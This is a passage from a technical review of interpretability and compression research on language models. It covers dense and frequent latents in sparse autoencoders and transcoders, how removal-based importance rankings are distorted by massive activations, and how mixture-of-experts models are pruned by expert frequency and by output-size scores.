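Chen and Batson at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion using a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts what the feed-forward layers will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding the stream itself. They looked at the ten densest of the 30 million features in a transcoder for a Claude Haiku model and found a plausible interpretation for six. Most of the six were simple, such as one that responded to content words, another to commas and another to line breaks.

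This surprised Chen and Batson because large dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. A dictionary of 30 million features could easily have replaced a comma feature with thousands of features for commas in particular contexts. Since the broad features remained, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. This is a guess from a small sample, and the note reports no causal tests on these features.

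The transcoder's dense features did not form opposite pairs. Even a feature for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and a feature for possible sentence endings had a similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson point out that there is no reason to expect pairs here, because a transcoder's features represent changes made by the network, and two features that fire in opposite situations needn't have opposite effects. An SAE, by contrast, needs two latents to represent both halves of a line. So opposite pairs seem to result from how an SAE represents a quantity, while interpretable dense features appear in both SAEs and transcoders.

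### Blends of rarer signals

Sun and colleagues themselves suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of sparse features. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 30 unrelated concepts each occur on 1% of tokens, and their directions all overlap slightly with one latent's encoder vector. If any one of them is enough to activate the latent, it fires on

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% of tokens.

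If a latent responds to a direction shared by 30 concepts, its firing indicates only that at least one of them is probably present. Every firing has a meaningful cause, but a researcher who reads a sample of them will find nothing in common. Deleting the shared direction and retraining the autoencoder can't distinguish this case from a truly dense signal, because the dense latent disappears in both.

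Dense latents can also appear when an SAE lets too many latents fire on each token. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the smallest GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, and varied k, the number of latents active per token. Dense latents became more common at around k = 256, and there were many at k = 512, where latents were also noticeably harder to interpret. In an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. At that density, an SAE can learn the directions that explain the most variance and use them on most tokens.

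Too small a k might cause blending for a different reason. If a token contains three of the 30 concepts, separate latents would take three of the k places, while a blended latent would take only one. Gao and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they measured how well individual latents matched 61 known properties of text, such as its sentiment or language, and found that the match first improved and then got worse as k increased.

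Sparsity settings are unlikely to explain all dense latents. The ones in GPT-2 recurred across SAEs of different sizes, and the principal-component pair in Gemma persisted when Sun and colleagues changed both the sparsity and the number of latents. For the other five classes, they used one SAE size and one sparsity level per layer, so some of those latents might disappear at a different setting.

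### Penalising high frequencies

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by changing the training objective. Their penalty for a latent that fires on a share f of tokens is

penalty = λ × f × (1 + f ÷ f₀),

where f₀ is a frequency that the researcher chooses (they tried 0.1 and 0.01). For latents much rarer than f₀, this is almost the same as the usual penalty. For much denser ones, it grows with the square of the frequency. With f₀ = 0.1, ten latents at 5% each cost 0.75λ in total, while nine at 1% and one at 41% cost about 2.19λ. Under the usual penalty, both sets cost the same.

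The experiment used SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and left the distribution of firing frequencies among the others almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the usual penalty at the same L0.

To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict the latent's activity on new text. Latents that fired on more tokens tended to score worse at every sparsity level, both in standard JumpReLU SAEs and in SAEs trained with the new penalty. The researchers also argue against weighting every latent equally in an SAE's average score. An SAE could devote nearly all its latents to specific word pairs, which are easy to describe, while a few thousand uninterpretable latents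 did most of the reconstruction. When the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fired, SAEs with the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs.

The low scores of dense latents may partly reflect how they are tested. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain latent 7541 from examples of where it fires. When the examples came from a single text, the model gave specific explanations, such as mentions of a particular band. When they came from different texts, its explanations were vague, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". A test that mixes texts will therefore give a context-binding latent a low score even if the model that contains it uses it consistently. Other tests overrate dense latents. Gao and colleagues found that their method, which explains latents with short word patterns, rated very dense latents as easy to explain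 because almost any pattern correctly predicts that such a latent will fire.

Smith and colleagues list several doubts about their own penalty. Dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet, or some might be legitimate and others not, in which case a penalty on frequency alone is too crude. The penalty might also just split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to understand. Such a split lowers the total penalty. With f₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens incurs a penalty of 1.2λ, but four latents that divide its firings equally incur a total of only 0.525λ.

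A reader of their post raised a related objection: dense latents may be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens, so splitting them would make the SAE represent the model less accurately. One of the researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible and they had released the method as an idea for others to build on.

### What newer SAE suites do

Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted a version of the penalty for its next large release. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the residual-stream SAEs that were measured, adding an aggressive penalty on dense latents to the main sparsity penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Among the remaining latents, those that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable.

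The absence of dense latents from this suite is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals. Distance from the start of the text, for example, has a value on every token. If the model represents it, the SAE has to split it among several rarer latents, leave it in the reconstruction error, or capture only its more extreme values. The limit also rules out a single latent for all nouns, because nouns make up more than 10% of ordinary English text.

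Other researchers want to recover such broad categories. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* presents SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that use Matryoshka training, in which progressively larger parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activations on their own. The smallest part has few latents, so it tends to learn general ones. The post argues that these SAEs should be much better at finding frequent concepts such as parts of speech, which standard SAEs break up through feature absorption. For example, a noun latent in a standard SAE may stop firing on "dog" because a more specific dog latent already covers it. *Gemma Scope 2* combines Matryoshka training with the frequency penalty, so its training both encourages general latents and penalizes them for firing too often.

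Another option is to represent dense structure without using latents for it. *Gemma Scope 2* includes transcoders with a skip connection, a single matrix that acts on every token alongside the sparse latents:

output = (contribution of the active latents) + offset + (matrix × input).

McDougall and colleagues added the matrix to capture the parts of a feed-forward layer that behave linearly, and it improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. It could also absorb some signals that would otherwise need dense latents. A researcher would then have to look for those signals in the matrix instead of the list of latents.

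## Do the features that fire most, or do most damage when removed, matter most?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have to choose which to examine first. They can rank latents by how often each one fires or by how much worse the model predicts text without it. The top of either ranking is an unreliable guide to which latents matter most. The most frequent latents often aren't the ones that affect the output most, and in many models the latents whose removal does the most damage are artifacts of a particular training run.

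### Firing rate and effect on the output

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that typically only about 0.02–0.04% of an SAE's latents fire on more than 90% of inputs, which would be three to seven latents out of 16,384. The highest share was 10.18%, in a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested whether firing often goes with having an effect. They measured effects with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input and runs the rest of the model to see what changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from gradients. Each latent's score is

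score = average over inputs of |slope × activation|,

where the slope is how fast the model's output changes as the latent's activation changes. They call a latent causal if its score exceeds a threshold, which in their main experiment only the top 2% of latents in a reference SAE pass.

Latents that fired rarely were more likely to be causal in three of the four SAE types tested: standard ReLU SAEs, gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) and p-annealing SAEs (whose sparsity penalty changes during training). The rank correlations between how often a latent fired and whether it was causal ranged from −0.70 to −0.10. In TopK SAEs, latents that fired often were more likely to be causal, with a correlation of +0.74.

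One can rewrite the score to see what a negative correlation requires:

score = firing rate × average of |slope × activation| when the latent fires.

A rare latent scores higher than a frequent one only if its average effect when it fires more than makes up for its rarity. For example, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens with an average effect of 5 scores 0.05, while one that fires on 20% of tokens with an average effect of 0.1 scores 0.02.

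Sarkar and Deka attribute the TopK exception to how these SAEs choose which latents fire. Only the k largest activations are kept, so latents with large activations fire more often, and the score also rises with activation size. ReLU SAEs have no such limit, so a latent can fire weakly on many tokens without affecting the output much.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Sarkar and Deka had predicted a correlation above 0.70 across all 20 SAEs and found 0.24. They also don't make clear whether each data point is a latent or a whole SAE. If it is an SAE, each type has only about five points, and with five points, two unrelated quantities would show a rank correlation of 0.70 or stronger, positive or negative, almost a quarter of the time. Still, these results give no reason to choose latents by firing rate outside TopK SAEs.

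The inputs that activate a latent can also be a poor guide to how it affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent one score for how well it captures patterns in the input and another for whether it has an understandable effect on the output. Few latents scored highly on both. Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded latents with low output scores.

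### How far to trust the causal score

On 1,000 random latents, Sarkar and Deka's attribution scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, rising above 0.95 among the top 5%. But the correlation was only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, and the correlation with mean ablation was not reliably different from zero. So removing a latent with a high attribution score may do little damage. The low correlation with zero ablation is puzzling, because slope × activation is itself a rough estimate of the effect of setting the activation to zero. A small sample may partly explain it, since its reported p-value of 0.01 implies only about 50 latents.

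The score also depends heavily on activity. In the reference SAE, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 328 of the 16,384 latents counted as causal. Replacing the trained encoder with a random matrix made nearly every latent fire, and 3,040 counted as causal. Keeping the trained encoder but giving the latents random output directions still left 225 that counted as causal. A latent can therefore pass the threshold without a learned output direction.

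Which latents are causal also varies with the text. Earlier work had identified 56 latents that Pythia 70M uses to match verbs to their subjects. 55 of them were among the top 5% by score on sentences that test this skill, but the score picked out only 4% of them on general text.

### Wider SAEs add more firing latents than causal ones

In their main experiment, Sarkar and Deka compared seven SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the largest with 64 times as many latents as the smallest. They kept the threshold fixed and chose SAEs with about the same number of active latents per token.

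| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on more than 0.01% of tokens | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6-fold |
| Count as causal | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35-fold |

In the smallest SAE, about one in 49 firing latents was causal, compared with about one in 175 in the largest. Sarkar and Deka argue that a layer has a limited number of directions that affect the output, at most 2,304 in this model, the width of its residual stream. Once an SAE covers most of them, extra latents can only describe the activations in more detail.

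Wide SAEs tend to split broad latents into narrower ones that share the original's score, which could produce some of the same gap. Suppose a latent scores three times the threshold and a wider SAE splits it into four equal parts. Each part scores 0.75 times the threshold, so the causal count falls by one and the firing count rises by three, although the four latents together affect the output as much as the original did. Sarkar and Deka suspect that splitting caused an odd dip in their results, where the causal count fell from 328 to 171 before it rose. The extra latents in a wide SAE may matter jointly even if few of them pass the threshold.

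The size of the gap also depends on the threshold and the set of SAEs. At the original threshold and stricter ones, the causal count grew between 3.1-fold and 4.4-fold. It grew 12-fold when the threshold was about three times lower, and 21-fold, faster than the firing count, when it was ten times lower. The result therefore failed the robustness check that the researchers had set in advance. An appendix describes another check in which growth stayed between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold even at a quarter of the original threshold, which seems inconsistent with the 12-fold figure. In a series where wider SAEs also had more active latents per token, the causal count rose from 328 to 28,801.

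So the gap is clearest for latents with strong effects. In smaller tests on TopK, JumpReLU and standard SAEs, the causal count grew only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold as width increased 16-fold.

### Latents that recur across training runs

There is also evidence in favour of frequent latents, from work on whether an SAE finds the same latents when researchers retrain it from a different random starting point. It often finds different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across runs.

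In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting point. They called a latent stable if it had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing stable latents also did far more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity.

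The automatic descriptions of the two groups also differed. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. So in this SAE, the latents that fired more often tended to be more useful and to respond to larger units of language. But both groups consist mostly of rare latents, and the difference between firing rates of 0.18% and 0.44% has little bearing on dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens.

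### The most damaging latents rarely recur

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in seven of ten language models, the latents that did the most damage when removed were less likely than others to recur in every run. This is surprising because the model should constrain the directions of those latents most tightly. Removing a latent also looks like a better test than counting its firings, since it measures a change in the model's behaviour.

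They trained several TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each model and ranked the latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they zeroed each one. They counted a latent as recurring if a latent in another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most damaging latents did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Yet removing one latent from this SAE could raise perplexity by 17%, which would normally suggest that the latent is important.

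The table gives the share of latents that recur in another run. The last two columns are for two corrections proposed by Delisle and Tan, described later in this section. PC1, the first principal component, is the direction along which activations vary most.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All latents | Top 50 by damage | Top 50, PC1-aligned latents left out | Top 50, SAE trained without PC1 |
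|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The problem is confined to the top of the ranking, but a researcher with limited time will start there. Among the 300 latents in GPT-2 that did the most damage when removed, 60% recurred, a higher share than in the SAE as a whole. This probably explains why Gerasimov and colleagues found stable latents more important than unstable ones when they compared random samples of each.

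Other measures of importance have the same weakness. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 latents by mean ablation, only 4% of the top 50 recurred. When they ranked them by slope × activation, which is nearly Sarkar and Deka's formula, 12.5% did. On Gemma 2 2B, the model in the width experiment, zero ablation picked latents that recur, but the top 50 by slope × activation recurred less often than average (45.5% against 58.1%). The two studies used different types of SAE, so this is only a hint that unstable latents affected the causal counts.

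### How removing one latent breaks a cancellation

PC1 dominates because of massive activations, the enormous and nearly constant values that a few tokens carry. Suppose 1% of tokens lie 3,000 units out along one direction and the rest lie at zero. The variance along that direction is

0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² = 89,100.

If the other directions have a combined variance of 1,000, this one accounts for 98.9% of the total. An SAE trained to minimise squared error must first reconstruct this direction accurately.

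It can do so in many ways. The simplest is to use one latent that points along PC1. But two latents that mostly point elsewhere can do the job equally well if their other parts cancel. Say the SAE has to produce 100 units along PC1, and it has two latents with the directions

0.2 × PC1 + 0.98 × u and 0.2 × PC1 − 0.98 × u,

where u is some direction at right angles to PC1. If both have an activation of 250, each contributes 50 units along PC1. The first also adds 245 units along u, and the second subtracts them. The total is exactly 100 units of PC1.

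Removing one of the two latents takes away half of the PC1 signal and leaves 245 units along u with nothing to cancel them, so the error has a length of 250. Removing both would leave an error of only 100. Each latent looks extremely important when removed alone because its partner is still there.

Another training run can use a different direction in place of u. Its two latents would rebuild PC1 just as exactly, but their cosine similarity to the first pair would be only 0.04 in magnitude. Delisle and Tan prove that a lone signal along one direction has infinitely many exact reconstructions of this kind. They call the partly aligned latents tiles because a group of them together covers PC1. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. A few SAEs also had one or two latents that pointed almost straight along PC1, and these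 recurred in every run. Gemma 2 2B had two, which is consistent with the opposite pair of dense latents Sun and colleagues found along the same direction in that model.

To check where the damage comes from, the researchers split the contribution of each top-50 latent into its part along PC1 and the rest. In GPT-2, removing only the rest did 97.5% as much damage as removing the full contribution, although the SAE still rebuilt PC1 as well as before. This rules out the loss of PC1 as the main cause but doesn't prove that cancellation is the cause, since an ordinary latent unrelated to PC1 would give the same result. In the Gemma models, where the top latents do recur, removing only the rest did about 106% as much damage.

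The evidence for cancellation is better when latents are considered together. In GPT-2, the increases in prediction loss from removing each of the top 50 latents separately added up to 4.83 nats, but removing 455 PC1-aligned latents all at once increased the loss by only 2.39 nats. In Qwen2.5 7B, the total of the squared lengths of the aligned latents' parts outside PC1 was 457 times the squared length of the sum of those parts. This ratio is about 1 for random groups of latents, so nearly everything the aligned latents added outside PC1 cancelled out.

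PC1 itself fits the description of bookkeeping. Simple classifiers for topic, sentiment or emotion were 80.0% accurate on GPT-2's activations with or without PC1, but 38% accurate, close to guessing, on PC1 alone. The model still depends on PC1, since fixing it at its average over all tokens raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 2.58 to 8.44. Using the average for each token position instead left GPT-2's loss at 3.93, so GPT-2 depends mainly on a constant at the first position. An important, nearly constant direction can therefore make a changing set of latents look important.

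### Why TopK allows tiles

In the example, the two tiles have a total activation of 500, while a single latent along PC1 would need only 100. A standard ReLU SAE penalises total activation, which favours the single latent, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

Delisle and Tan tested this by adding such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. The share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, so the penalty did not replace the tiles with a single latent. But 72% of these latents now recurred, compared with 3% before. The penalty therefore seems to work by making different runs learn the same partly aligned latents, which is not quite what the two-latent example suggests.

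### 99.96% of the variance

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the share of variance explained. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere).

In Qwen2.5 7B, w is 0.99888, and the SAE rebuilds PC1 so well that the first term is almost zero. It leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but that part has a weight of only 0.00112:

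0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.00037.

The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance. An SAE that rebuilt PC1 perfectly and replaced everything else with its average would still explain 99.89%.

The reported error understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 1 ÷ (1 − w), which Delisle and Tan call the dominance factor. For Qwen2.5 7B, it is about 890. Because the factor differs between models, it can reverse comparisons between them:

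| Model | Variance explained, total | Variance explained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.17% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.33% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.33% | 78.3% |

By the usual measure, the SAE for Qwen2.5 7B is the best of the five and the SAE for Gemma 2 9B is the worst. But the Qwen SAE is the worst when measured only outside the first principal component (PC1).

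### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a fix called bypass. They compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. When they insert the SAE's reconstruction into the language model, they add the PC1 component back, so the model keeps the signal it depends on.

In the seven affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents now recurred. Reconstruction error outside PC1 also fell, by 33.9% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 0.115 with the standard SAE and by 0.065 with bypass, a 44% smaller increase. In the other models, bypass shrank the increase by at most 11%.

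The gain probably comes from freed capacity. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in a standard SAE for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B were aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, about 27 were aligned with it in Qwen, compared with three or fewer in the other two, which may be why Qwen improved most. Bypass has a slight advantage because it stores the PC1 value as well as its 64 latents. With one fewer latent to compensate, it kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models.

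For an existing SAE, leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking is a correction that takes less compute. This excluded at most 3.9% of the latents, and the top 50 then recurred about as often as they did with bypass. In GPT-2, the average damage from removing one of the top 50 also fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the top 50's apparent importance had come from the excluded latents.

The researchers then checked whether the corrected rankings find latents that control behaviour. They picked five latents from each ranking's top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are", and did not switch when the copied activations came from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed. With the standard ranking, no edits succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B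 or Qwen2.5 7B. After bypass, 7%, 38% and 2% succeeded, respectively, and the correction that needs less compute gave similar figures. In Pythia 160M, no edits succeeded under any ranking. The corrected rankings are better, but still far from reliable for finding the latents behind a given skill.

The correction also doesn't make the most damaging latents unusually easy to interpret. Delisle and Tan tested this by having one language model describe the latents and another check the descriptions, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In GPT-2, the top 100 latents scored 0.47 before bypass and 0.73 after, while random latents scored about 0.75 both times. When the two language models swapped roles, the top latents improved less, from 0.67 to 0.72. Sarkar and Deka also found no sign that latents with larger effects have clearer meanings. A language model rated the 20 latents they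 scored highest for effect as slightly less coherent than 20 others.

### Where the problem doesn't arise

The top of the ranking was already stable in both Gemma 2 models, where PC1 has a smaller share of the variance, and bypass changed little. When Delisle and Tan used ReLU SAEs with the standard penalty, the top was stable in every model, with 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurring. Stability also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 recurred without any correction.

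In some models, the first token causes most of the problem. Excluding it lowers the first principal component's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. In GPT-2, ignoring the model's prediction at the first position when ranking latents raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 5.5% to 70%, with no retraining.

The method of removal also matters. Where a latent fires, one can replace its value with another of its own nonzero values instead of zeroing it, which changes only its strength. With this method, 83% of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 recurred under the standard SAE, but only 27.5% did in Pythia 1.4B, so it doesn't reliably solve the problem.

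Many published SAEs avoid the inflated scores because their developers rescaled the activations or dropped extreme ones before training. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the median error outside PC1 was 2% to 5% larger than the total error. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice as large, and in Qwen Scope, it was 99 times as large when all tokens were included. Delisle and Tan then left out the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors, roughly as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training, and the median error outside PC1 was only about 3% larger than the total error in the early and middle layers.

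## What goes wrong when a network is pruned by activity?

The simplest way to choose which parts of a network to prune is to run sample inputs through it and pick the least active parts. *Network Trimming*, a 2016 paper on image networks, applied this rule to neurons. It counted how often each ReLU neuron output exactly zero, deleted the neurons with the largest share of zeros, and retrained the rest. The rule is safe for neurons that always output zero, because they contribute nothing.

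Even in less extreme cases, pruning by activity can keep redundant parts and remove unique ones. Suppose a layer has three parts but room for only two. A and B each respond to 20% of tokens and do nearly the same thing, while C responds to 1% of tokens and is the only part that handles program code. Pruning by activity keeps A and B, so the model retains two near-copies of one function and loses the part that handles code. If the sample text contains little code, the average error barely changes and the mistake is easy to miss.

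Most of the recent evidence concerns experts, because large models save the most memory by losing some of them.

### Pruning experts by frequency

In a mixture-of-experts model, where experts take the place of a feed-forward layer, the router scores every expert for each token, selects the few with the highest scores (often eight), and turns those scores into weights that usually sum to one. The layer then computes

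output = sum over the selected experts of (router weight × expert's output).

Each token uses only a few experts, but all of them must stay in memory. Experts hold 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*).

Frequency pruning runs a sample of text, called calibration text, through the model and counts how many tokens the router sends to each expert. It then deletes the least-used experts in each layer, and the router sends their tokens to the next-best experts.

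He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, pruned DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by activity. The model has 64 experts per layer and uses six per token. When they kept only the 48 most-used experts in each layer, average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems fell from 79.7% to 69.4%. With 32 experts it was 60.4%, and with 16 it was 2.8%. Keeping 24 of the 32 experts in GPT-OSS-20B lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 64.5%. They conclude that even rarely used experts hold knowledge the model needs.

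The results support a weaker conclusion. Nearly half of the first loss came from one set of problems, GSM8K, where accuracy dropped from 82.6% to 49.0%. But accuracy also dropped to 57.9% when the researchers kept all 64 experts and used five per token instead of six. The model's performance on these problems seems sensitive to almost any change in its experts. Deleting 16 random experts per layer would show how much of the loss comes from removing any quarter of the experts.

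### Counting what an expert adds

Frequency also ignores how much an expert contributes when the router selects it. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, worked out the error that pruning causes on a single token. If they delete expert j and the router promotes expert i in its place, the main part of the error is at most

router weight of j × (length of j's output + length of i's output).

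The replacement i varies from token to token, so their score uses only the part of this bound that depends on j alone:

REAP score = average, over the tokens that the expert handles, of (router weight × length of its output).

Some pruning methods score each expert using an average over only the tokens it handles, then delete the experts with the lowest scores. An expert used on one token in a thousand can therefore outrank one used on one token in ten.

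An earlier score, expert activation norm (EAN), adds up the lengths of an expert's outputs over all the tokens it handles, so it depends on both how often the expert is used and how large its outputs are. The table gives the average percentage scores on coding benchmarks after pruning by each method.

| Model | Experts removed | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
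| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 63.1 | 28.4 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |

Frequency pruning did as well as the other methods when it removed a quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B. Even when it removed half, it scored slightly higher than REAP on mathematics in that model (86.5% against 85.7%). But it almost destroyed the coding ability of the two largest models.

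EAN also favours experts that receive many tokens, but it avoided the collapse. The main fault of frequency pruning here therefore seems to be that it ignores the size of an expert's output, and counting tokens seems to do less harm. REAP improved on EAN by a smaller amount, and this gain may come from the router weights as well as from the averaging.

EAN scores an expert by the total size of its outputs, while REAP uses the average size per token. Suppose expert A handles 2,000 tokens and adds a vector of length 0.1 to each, while expert B handles 50 tokens and adds a vector of length 3. If we ignore router weights, A's total is 200 and B's is 150, so EAN would delete B. REAP would delete A, because its average is only 0.1. This causes a larger total error but protects the few tokens on which B matters a lot. That may suit code, where one wrong token can break a program.

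Tseng and colleagues compared five pruning methods in 54 conditions that differed in model, calibration text, share of experts removed and benchmark. Frequency pruning came last in 43 of them, and REAP came last in five.

### Busy experts that duplicate each other

Frequency, EAN and REAP all score each expert separately, so any of them can keep two experts that do the same thing. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They look for the set of experts whose combined output best reproduces that of the original layer. There are about 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of 128 experts, too many to try, so their method, OptEP, gives each expert an adjustable number between 0 and 1, optimises all the numbers together, and keeps the experts with the highest ones. An expert's number depends on what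 the others already contribute, which lowers a duplicate's number.

One version of OptEP also corrects for frequency by giving each token the weight

weight = sum over the token's experts of 1 ÷ (number of tokens that the expert handles).

Each expert then contributes the same total weight over the calibration text, however rarely the router uses it. At the heaviest pruning levels, OptEP beat the best rival method by up to 15 percentage points on Qwen3-30B. This gain reflects both the selection of experts and a second step that adjusts the weights of the remaining ones.

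Tseng and colleagues instead consider whether experts handle the same tokens. Suppose two experts each add a vector of length 1, in the same direction, to the tokens they handle. If they handle two different tokens, deleting both experts causes a squared error of 1 on each token, or 2 in total. If they handle the same token, the error has length 2, so the squared error is 4. Deleting two experts that handle the same tokens can therefore do more damage than expected from their separate scores.

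For each pair of experts, HOPE multiplies the sizes of their contributions on the tokens they share to get a pairwise term. It then deletes the set of experts with the smallest total of individual and pairwise terms. HOPE had the best average rank of the five methods, and at high pruning rates it beat REAP on long programming tasks by up to 6.1 percentage points. But because it uses only the sizes of the contributions, two experts whose outputs cancel get the same pairwise term as two that reinforce each other, if the sizes are the same. HOPE also can't detect duplicate experts that handle different tokens.

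Some models may contain many near-identical experts. Training usually includes a load-balancing term that pushes the router to use all experts about equally, and if it succeeds completely, frequency gives no basis for choosing which to prune. Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, argue that load balancing filled Qwen3.5-35B with near-copies. They described each of the 256 experts in a layer by 14 numbers, which show how its activity divides among four kinds of reasoning step and among ten stages of a solution. In every layer, the average cosine similarity between these profiles exceeded 0.886.

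The profiles show when an expert is active but not what it computes. Any two experts that are active evenly throughout a solution will have similar profiles, even if their outputs are unrelated. Tsao and colleagues also report that removing 10% or 20% of the experts by this measure did not degrade the model's reasoning. That is better evidence that the removed experts were copies, but it isn't proof, because frequency pruning removed 25% of the experts in Qwen3-30B with almost no loss on code.

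### A method that uses frequency with success

Frequency can still be useful alongside other information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *PRIME*, a method that keeps some experts, merges others into them and deletes the rest. It minimises

sum over merged experts of (frequency × distance to the expert it joins) + λ × sum over deleted experts of frequency,

where the distance compares the experts' average outputs and λ sets the cost of deletion. A high frequency doesn't guarantee that an expert survives intact. A busy expert with a near-duplicate has a short distance to it, so merging the two costs little.

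Huang and colleagues tested the role of frequency by treating all experts as equally frequent, which lowered scores at every compression level. With 72 of the 128 experts per layer left in Qwen3-30B, this change lowered the coding average from 72.1% to 65.6% and the multiple-choice average from 60.4% to 56.0%.

Huang and colleagues also report that REAP collapsed at this level, while PRIME still solved 87.5% of GSM8K problems. This conflicts with the results of Lasby and colleagues, whose REAP-pruned version of the same model solved 87.7% with only 64 experts per layer. The calibration text may explain the difference. Lasby and colleagues used about 2.1 million tokens of mathematical text for this test, while Huang and colleagues used about 65,000 tokens of mixed web text, code and mathematics. In the smaller sample, an expert that handles one token in a thousand is used about 65 times, so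 its REAP score is a noisy average. PRIME gives such an expert little weight, so PRIME should be less sensitive to the noise.

### Super experts

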